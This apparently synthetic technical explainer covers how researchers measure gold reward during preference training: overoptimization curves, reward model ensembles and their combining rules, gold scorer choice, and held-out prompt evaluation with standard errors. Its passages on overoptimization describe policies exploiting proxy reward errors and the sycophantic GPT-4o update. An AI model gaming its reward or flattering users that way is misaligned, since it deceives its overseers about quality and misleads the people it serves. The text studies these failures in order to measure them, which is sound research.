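# Measuring gold reward during preference training: reward model ensembles, sliding windows, held-out prompts and seeds

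## What gold reward is and why it is tracked during training

Preference training improves a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The scores only approximate what people want, so a language model that trains on them for long enough can find responses that score well but that people would reject. Researchers who study this problem use another, more trusted score, called the gold reward, which they keep out of training and use only to measure progress.

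### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later work built on. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3, a model that continues text, on example answers from about 40 hired labellers to produce the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, and its action is a response to a prompt.

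Next, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, in place of a prediction of the next word. It learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

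P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning until a zero point is chosen. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

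Such a model often fails to match labellers' choices. In that project, labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Some of the mismatch is real disagreement between people and some is error, but the reward the policy receives does not distinguish the two.

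The policy then trains against the reward model, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). One round goes like this:

1. The policy receives a batch of prompts and samples a response to each. A response that the policy samples during training is a rollout.
2. The reward model scores each finished rollout. This score is the proxy reward, since it stands in for the preferences of real people.
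3. The training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy.
4. PPO changes the policy's weights so that responses which did better than expected become more probable, and the others less so. It also clips the update: past a set limit, moving a token's probability any further earns nothing.

Each round samples new rollouts from the policy updated in the previous round, so the reward model scores text that is less and less like the text it was trained on.

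The penalty in step 3 exists for that reason. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) adds the reward model's score only at the last token of a response, but subtracts η[log π(token) − log π_init(token)] at every token (a word or piece of a word), where π is the current policy, π_init the initial one and η a small constant. If a token's probability was 0.1 under the initial policy and is 0.4 now, the log of the ratio is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and at η = 0.05, that paper's usual setting, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward. The sum of the log ratios over a response, averaged over many rollouts, estimates the KL divergence between the two policies, which is measured in nats, starts at zero and grows as the policies separate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's output near the samples used to train the reward model. Most RLHF implementations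 still use it, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Overoptimization

A penalty of this kind limits the drift but does not correct the reward model's errors. Overoptimization occurs when continued training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. In a typical run, both rewards rise at first, and then only the proxy reward keeps rising.

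Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at its assigned task of earning a high score from the reward model, and may do so on new prompts too, but that score is an imperfect measure of what training is meant to improve.

Such a run can look healthy, as a case from a deployed product shows. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model endorse almost anything users said about themselves. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it withdrew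 the update three days after release.

The proxy reward can't be used to detect this, because it goes up in both good and bad runs. Checking with people repeatedly during training is expensive, because the effects are small, each estimate needs many labels, and measuring the shape of the curve takes many estimates.

### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model instead. This model, the gold scorer, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy and always preferred the one with the higher gold reward. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged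 from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so all of them were smaller than the gold scorer.

They then optimised a policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, against a single proxy. The gold scorer supplied the labels beforehand and scored the policy's responses afterwards, but the policy received no gold reward during optimisation. Because a gold score takes only a pass through a model, they could take as many measurements as they needed to plot a curve.

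The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of runs. Best-of-n involves no training. The policy samples n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. To make runs comparable, all scores were shifted so that the initial policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one.

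The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL as the measure of distance from the initial policy, two short formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, and the constants α and β take separate values for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast optimisation raises the gold reward, and β sets how fast those gains shrink. Larger proxies had smaller β, and in the reinforcement learning runs the same α fit every proxy size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. Alternatives without that flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

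### Where the curves peak

The peak matters most in practice, since it marks the point at which to stop. It lies where the slope of R is zero.

For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at d = α/2β. Putting this back into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. (Gao and colleagues caption a plot of predicted maximum gold scores with the expression α/2β, but that is the peak's position, not its height.)

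For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point the bracket α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd.

The values of α and β in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 0.6/0.3 = 2, or 4 nats, with a height of 0.36/0.6 = 0.60. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a height of 0.2 × 4.48 ≈ 0.90.

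| KL (nats) | d | n for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4.48 | out of reach | – | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | – | 0.67 |

The curves are flat near the top, so the peak is hard to locate in noisy data. On the best-of-n curve, moving half a unit of d to either side of the peak lowers the gold reward by only βδ² = 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04. An experimenter whose measurements have an error that large cannot tell whether the peak is at 2 nats or 6, though its height is much easier to estimate.

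Random error in the reward model would not make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues show this in a simple case where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy reward then partly selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, only Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. This is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true at ordinary lengths but false at extreme ones.

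The square root in d also has some theoretical support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy at a KL divergence of K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over the initial policy, for any positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), so the ceiling on the gain grows in proportion to d. The data impose a second ceiling, which grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They tested the second prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and M between 600 and 300,000. In their main experiment, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. Either way, returns diminish steeply. Increasing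 M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%.

### One question and many

All these curves are averages over many prompts. An appendix to the paper by Gao and colleagues shows best-of-n results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Response with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
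| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward necessarily rises throughout, because the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring response from an ever larger pool. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again, ending at its highest value. Someone who saw only this riddle would conclude that overoptimization does not occur. The rise and fall in gold reward appears when results are averaged over enough questions to even out their individual quirks.

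The table also shows that the gold scorer can be wrong. The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold scorer rated the pothole answer higher. This does no harm in the synthetic design, where gold scores are the truth by definition, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply a result to human preferences. Gao and colleagues name the gap between their labels and actual human intent as the main limitation of their work.

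### From raw scores to a published curve

Researchers still use the design, with newer models in each role. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of small judge models and tracked them with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Their gold reward is an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons. One policy, which learned from a specially trained judge, peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. Another, which learned from an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, had a lower peak but was at 542 at the same step. The ranking of the two judges therefore depends on whether one uses peak or final gold reward.

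Whether gold reward appears to decline can also depend on how far the measurements extend. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found no rise and fall in gold reward under best-of-n up to n = 256, so it looked for one under reinforcement learning instead. A pool of 256 corresponds to only 4.5 nats. On the illustrative best-of-n curve above, an experiment that stopped there would end at 0.597, just past the peak of 0.600, and would show no clear decline.

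Gold reward curves are also the main evidence on proposed remedies, among them the reward model ensemble, in which several reward models score the same response and the experimenter combines their scores into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, judged their ensembles chiefly by such curves. Anyone who draws one has to settle six things:

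- The scorer. Raychev and colleagues put part of one comparison to a different judge model, which sided with the gold judge's favoured method in only 42 of 80 cases.
- The prompts. The gold reward can come from the rollouts that training produces anyway or from a fixed set of held-out prompts, and the size of the set limits the precision. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts with 8,192 responses to each.
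- The smoothing. An average over neighbouring steps makes a noisy curve readable, but it can also flatten a peak or shift it.
- The horizontal axis. Training steps, KL divergence and its square root give the same run different shapes, and two runs at the same step may lie at very different distances from their initial policies.
- The training seeds, the random numbers that fix initialisation, data order and sampling. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO results over three seeds and used a single seed for the other PPO plots.
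- The summary number. A table has room for one figure per run, usually the peak or the final value, and the run that fell from 803 to 501 shows how far apart those can be.

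## Setting up the reward model ensemble and the gold scorer

Experimenters set up the reward model ensemble and the gold scorer before training, and their decisions about either one can change the reward curve.

### Training the members

The standard way to build an ensemble is to train the same reward model several times. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new last layer, which outputs the score. Every member trained on all the data, because members trained on less perform worse. Their reward models predicted 60 to 75% of validation pairs correctly. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs, since human labellers disagree about that often.

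In this experiment, validation loss would have been a poor guide for the simpler plan of training five models and keeping only the one with the lowest loss. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

The pretraining seed can also vary. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. They could then build an ensemble from five fine-tunings of one pretrained model or from one fine-tuning of each pretrained model. Members with separate pretraining make less similar errors, but few groups can afford to pretrain a model five times.

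### Combining the scores

Let r₁ to r_k be the members' scores for one response, and let m be their mean. Five rules for turning them into a single reward are in use:

- Mean: m = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- Median: the middle score
- Minimum, or worst case: min rᵢ
- Mean minus λ times variance: m − λv, where v = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²
- Mean minus standard deviation: m − √v

Suppose five ensemble members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.8, and response B gets 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7.

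| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.06 | 0.64 |

The fifth member scores response A far higher than the others do. If that score is a mistake, it is the kind a policy learns to exploit. Because of that score, the mean ranks A above B, while the other four rules rank B first.

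Taking the minimum score across the ensemble gives the strongest protection against inflated scores, because the result is too high only if every member overrates the response. However, a good response gets a low score if even one member underrates it. The median ignores extreme scores in both directions, so it would also ignore a correct low score that only one member gave to a bad response.

The variance rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With λ = 0.5, response A's result under the rule would fall from 0.44 to −0.04, even though each member would still rank the responses in the same order. A value of λ that works for one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another whose scores are more spread out.

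Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three of these rules are versions of one formula:

reward = −β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)]

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with low scores, subject to a penalty set by β. The result approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty stops the adversary from shifting weight, and approaches the minimum as β falls to zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β), and this is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

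The approximation can be very inaccurate. For response A at β = 0.2, the full formula gives 0.41, while the variance rule with the matching λ of 2.5 gives −1.40, far below any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few scores. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for five members.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty coefficient as β, which would remove the need to tune λ. However, they note that β and the KL coefficient play different roles and need not be equal. Their suggestion would be a large change from existing practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the suggested formula gives λ = 50.

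### Giving the members a common zero

All the rules except the mean assume that a score of 0.7 means the same thing from every member. Preference training does not guarantee this, because it determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to all of a member's scores for prompt x changes none of its predicted preferences, and the constant can differ for every prompt and every member.

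If the fifth member's constant for this prompt is −3, it scores A at −0.2 and B at −2.3 and still predicts the same preference between them. But its scores are now the lowest for both responses, so they alone set the minimum. The minimum therefore switches to A, because this is the one member that overrates A. The variance and standard deviation rules also switch to A.

The median still favours B here, but larger differences between the constants would make it unreliable too. If the five constants were −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the median for both responses would be the third member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and median are meaningless if members have different constants. The mean is safe for comparing responses to one prompt, since the constants shift it equally for every response. In the example it falls by 0.6 for both, and A stays 0.2 ahead.

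Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and η is a small positive number. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second part is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. If a model scores a pair at 5 and 4, shifting both down by 4.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the difference and removes the penalty. All members train on the same pairs, so they all end up with roughly the same zero. (The paper prints the extra term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero. It has to be a penalty to do what the text describes.)

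Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Their ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, which may have kept the constants close together, but the loss did not require this.

A reward model trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, doesn't need the correction because its scores already have a fixed zero.

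Rescaling each member's scores is only a partial substitute. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract an offset μ from each member's raw scores and divide the result by a scale τ, using separate calibration data. This removes differences between members in overall level and spread, but not offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). This removes any constant that all the responses share, but it doesn't solve the problem for an ensemble that takes the minimum of its members' scores, because GRPO normalizes the reward after those scores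 are combined. Subtracting each member's own group average before combining the scores would avoid this.

### When the members' errors cancel

Once the members share a zero, the value of an ensemble depends on how similar their errors are. Afrin and Shihab treat a score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that varies between responses. Suppose that J members have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

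σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

and the expected disagreement between members, measured as the variance of their scores, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The ensemble is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. For five members with σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
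| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Adding members helps little when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of members is equivalent to only two independent ones. The table also shows a weakness in the variance and standard deviation rules. They penalise disagreement, but members disagree least when they make the same mistakes, which is when their mean is least reliable.

Optimisation makes the errors matter more because it favours responses whose scores are too high. If the errors are normally distributed and the prompt offset is removed, the ensemble mean overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of K responses by at most √(2V log K) on average, where V is the variance of the mean's error. With K = 100, this limit is 1.36 if the reward models' errors are uncorrelated and 2.35 if their correlation is 0.5.

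Analyzing the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. If all five add 0.5 to any response with a bulleted list, their scores are the same as if lists really made responses 0.5 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any shared error that depends on the response, and that detecting such an error requires either extra assumptions or a measurement from outside the ensemble.

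### Cheaper ensembles

Every member must score every rollout, so the memory and compute an ensemble needs grow in proportion to the number of members. Five 44-million-parameter members add little to what training a 1.4-billion-parameter policy already requires, but five 1.3-billion-parameter members total more than four times the size of that policy. Pan and colleagues consider ensembles too resource-intensive for large models that train on fresh rollouts. They instead use one reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards, and treat a wide range as a sign of uncertainty.

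Other methods share most of the weights among the ensemble's members. A multi-head ensemble has one frozen language model with several small output layers on top. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also leaves the pretrained model frozen and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. In both cases the members have the same pretraining, which limits how different their errors can be.

Weight averaging reduces the ensemble to a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and then averaged their weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Averaging works because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough together, so the method cannot merge models that were pretrained separately. The merged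 model also gives only one score per response, so it is not possible to take the minimum across several scores or penalise disagreement between them.

### Choosing the gold scorer

The most common gold scorer is a reward model larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. Dai, Chen and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter gold scorer on 57,000 preference pairs, then used it to relabel 30,000 examples for training proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They compared four-member ensembles and other methods with their own, which discourages the policy from producing tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. In both studies, as in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the gold scorer labelled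 the proxies' training data, so its judgments served as the ground truth.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained their proxies on human labels. Their gold scorer was a larger T5 model trained on the same labels, so it still gave only an estimate of human preference, though a better one than the proxies gave. The improvement was small on one task, comparing pairs of assistant replies, where the gold scorer predicted the human choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the largest proxies.

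They therefore added a second scorer, a prompted judge. This is a general language model, in their case PaLM 2, that picks the better of two responses. It compared each response from the trained policy with one from the initial policy. Because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, Eisenstein and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. The resulting win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained policy wins. It is easy to interpret, but it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one, and it can barely rise once a policy wins nearly every time.

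Elo ratings avoid that ceiling by comparing checkpoints with one another. Raychev and colleagues saved responses to the same 1,000 prompts every ten training steps, and their gold judge compared responses from different checkpoints. They then fitted a rating R to each checkpoint so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. By this formula, the policy whose rating fell from 803 to 501 would lose to its earlier version about 85% of the time.

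Dai and colleagues used Elo ratings in a second experiment, with GPT-4o in place of human judges. Ordinary PPO fell from 1,182 points at step 79 to 1,164 at step 158. The paper calls this a severe decline, but an 18-point difference corresponds to a win rate of only 52.5%, and the earlier checkpoint won 52.6% of the time in the direct comparison. Their method finished at 1,254, compared with 1,178 for the initial policy, and won 61.5% of its comparisons with that policy.

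Elo ratings are meaningful only within one set of contestants. Raychev and colleagues report a peak Elo of 961 for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first. In a larger tournament, the same combination peaks at 1,488.

The three kinds of scorer need very different amounts of compute. For a run with 47 checkpoints and 1,000 prompts, the usual size in that study, a reward model needs 47,000 passes, one for each response. A prompted judge that gives 16 verdicts per prompt for each checkpoint needs 752,000. A full Elo tournament compares 1,081 pairs of checkpoints on each prompt, which takes 1,081,000 verdicts, or twice that if the judge sees both orders. Best-of-n can take a lot of compute even with a reward model, because it needs so many responses. Coste and colleagues spent about 700 GPU-hours generating and scoring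 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 0.2 GPU-seconds per response.

| Study | Gold scorer | Source of the proxies' labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | Gold scorer | Average score, win rate |
| Dai and colleagues, main experiment | 8B reward model | Gold scorer | Average score, win rate |
| Dai and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4o | Existing preference dataset | Elo rating |
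| Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger T5 reward model, PaLM 2 | Mainly human preferences | Average score, win rate |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B judge | Gold scorer | Elo rating |

### Errors that the gold scorer shares with the proxy

A gold scorer can only be used to detect errors in the proxy that it doesn't share. If they share some errors, the policy raises the gold reward by exploiting them, and the gold reward curve overstates the policy's quality.

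Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the gold reward, and an error of its own, while the gold reward is the sum of true quality and the shared error. Suppose also that these three parts are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error. Selecting responses with one extra point of proxy reward then raises the gold reward by (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 on average but true quality by only 1/2 = 0.5, so the gold curve overstates the improvement by half.

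Separate training data does not fully prevent this. In an earlier experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one to train the policy and the other to measure it. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so the measurement may have understated the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same worry about their own T5 scorer, and chose PaLM 2 as a check because it had not seen the reward models' training data.

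The risk is greater in the study by Raychev and colleagues, where the gold judge and the proxies all come from the Qwen3 model family. Their main finding is that judges that answer directly usually train better policies than judges that reason first, but the gold judge also answers directly. They acknowledge that this similarity could explain part of the advantage. When they checked with a different judge, the direct-answer method won 42 to 38, which gives a 95% interval of 42% to 63% for its win rate. That interval is too wide to settle the question, and the second judge was also a Qwen3 model.

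The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but it compares stories one pair at a time, so it can't detect repetition across a policy's stories. In one of the settings with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

### Recentring, scaling and percentage gains

A gold scorer trained on preferences also has an arbitrary zero, and its unit means little on its own. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average to zero and the standard deviation to one, so a gold reward of 0.7 on their scale means that the average response is 0.7 standard deviations better than the initial policy's average.

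Recentring and scaling do not change the shape of a curve, the position of its peak or the ranking of the methods, as long as the experimenter applies the same numbers to every run. Recentring does change percentage gains. If a single reward model leads to a gold reward of 0.4 and an ensemble leads to 0.7, the difference is 0.3 and the gain is 75%. Adding 1 to both scores keeps the difference at 0.3 but reduces the gain to 21%. Subtracting 0.4 from the original scores also keeps the difference at 0.3, but the percentage gain is undefined because the first score is now zero.

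A lower baseline score can inflate a percentage improvement even if the improvement itself stays the same size. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved the final gold reward under best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels wrong. The second figure is more than twice the first, but the win rates in the same paper hardly differ. Against single reward models, the variance rule won 57.2% of comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones.

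## Scoring checkpoints on a fixed set of held-out prompts

The gold reward at a checkpoint is an average over responses, so it depends on which prompts the policy answers and how many responses the gold scorer rates. The most reliable approach is to test every checkpoint on the same prompts, which the policy never trains on, because changes in the average between checkpoints then can't come from a change of prompts.

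### The procedure

1. Before training, draw m prompts at random, remove them from the training data and save the list.
2. Fix the decoding settings, which control how the policy turns its probabilities into text. These include the temperature, the maximum length and the template around the prompt.
3. At each checkpoint, starting with the initial policy, sample k responses to every prompt and score them with the gold scorer.
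4. Average the k scores for each prompt, then average the m results. Keep the individual scores, because comparisons between checkpoints need them.
5. Repeat at set intervals.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) scored checkpoints on maths problems whose answers a program can check. They held out 1,000 problems from a set of about 53,000 and sampled 16 responses to each every 100 training steps. They measured the share of correct answers, but the same schedule works for gold reward.

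Evaluation takes a modest amount of compute if the gold scorer is a reward model. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, a 500-step run evaluated before training and then every ten steps needs 204,000 responses. Coste and colleagues needed 0.2 GPU-seconds per response for their best-of-n experiment. At that rate, the evaluations would take about 11 GPU-hours.

The held-out prompts should also be new to the proxy reward model. If the proxy trained on them, its scores on them are probably closer to the gold reward than its scores on other prompts, and the gap between the two rewards will look too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 80% of a preference dataset's training prompts for its reward models and the other 20% for the policy, and had a test set that neither trained on.

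Removing exact copies from the training data may not be enough. In *Rufus-Air*, a post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked nine million training examples against maths and science benchmarks. A search for shared eight-word phrases found 26 matches. A search for examples with similar meaning, followed by a manual check, found 42 more. Most of the 68 matches were copies or lightly reformatted versions of problems from a single 30-problem test.

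### The error at one checkpoint

The gold score of response j to prompt i has three parts:

s_ij = μ + b_i + w_ij

Here μ is the policy's true average over all prompts of this kind. The prompt effect b_i is the policy's average on prompt i minus μ, and its variance across prompts is σ_b². The response effect w_ij is response j's score minus the policy's average on prompt i, and its variance is σ_w².

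Averaging k responses to a prompt divides the variance of the response effect by k but leaves the prompt effect as it was, because all k responses share it. Each prompt's average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/k. Averaging over m independently chosen prompts divides this by m, so the squared standard error of the checkpoint's score is

SE² = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk)

Miller (2024) derives the same formula for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose the gold scores have a total variance of 1, with σ_b² = 0.6 and σ_w² = 0.4.

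| Prompts (m) | Responses per prompt (k) | Responses scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0.177 |
| 250 | 16 | 4,000 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 0.025 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.016 |

The top row shows the error from scoring one fresh batch of 32 rollouts. That error, 0.177, is almost a third of the peak gain of 0.60 on the illustrative best-of-n curve.

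With 1,000 prompts, the standard error never falls below √(0.6/1,000) ≈ 0.024, however many responses the policy generates. More responses give a better estimate of how the policy does on these prompts, but they don't correct for the fact that the list may be easier or harder than prompts in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the error from a finite choice of questions data noise and the error from sampling answers prediction noise. Data noise doesn't affect a claim about these 1,000 prompts alone, so the σ_b² term drops out and the standard error with one response per prompt is √(0.4/1,000) = 0.02.

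For a single checkpoint, a fixed number of responses therefore gives the smallest error when spread over as many prompts as possible. The three rows with 4,000 responses have errors of 0.050, 0.026 and 0.016.

The example's assumed split, with 0.6 of the variance between prompts and 0.4 within them, is close to measured values. Razin and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to a total variance of 1, using ten responses from the initial policy to each of 500 prompts. In four combinations of policy and gold scorer, the average variance within a prompt was 0.24 to 0.35, which leaves 0.65 to 0.76 between prompts. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than in the example. For most of their proxy reward models, the share within prompts was larger, up to 0.76, so the split in proxy scores is a poor guide to the split in gold scores.

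An experimenter can estimate both variances from any checkpoint with at least two responses per prompt. The sample variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, estimates σ_w². The variance of the prompt averages estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/k, so subtracting the estimate of σ_w²/k gives an estimate of σ_b². For example, if four responses per prompt give a within-prompt variance of 0.4 and the prompt averages have a variance of 0.7, the estimate of σ_b² is 0.7 − 0.4/4 = 0.6. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses to the same prompt more alike, so the ratio of the two variances can change during training and is worth checking again at a late checkpoint.

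The standard error is the standard deviation of the m prompt averages divided by √m. A common mistake is to treat all mk responses as independent. With 1,000 prompts and four responses each, this gives a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.026, which makes the error bars about 40% too short.

Related prompts, such as several questions about one document or one question in several languages, cause a similar problem. Their prompt effects are correlated, so the list holds less information than its length suggests. For groups of c prompts whose scores have correlation ρ, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 + (c − 1)ρ. Miller found that accounting for such groups raised the standard error on MGSM, a maths test with each problem in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard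 error tripled.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

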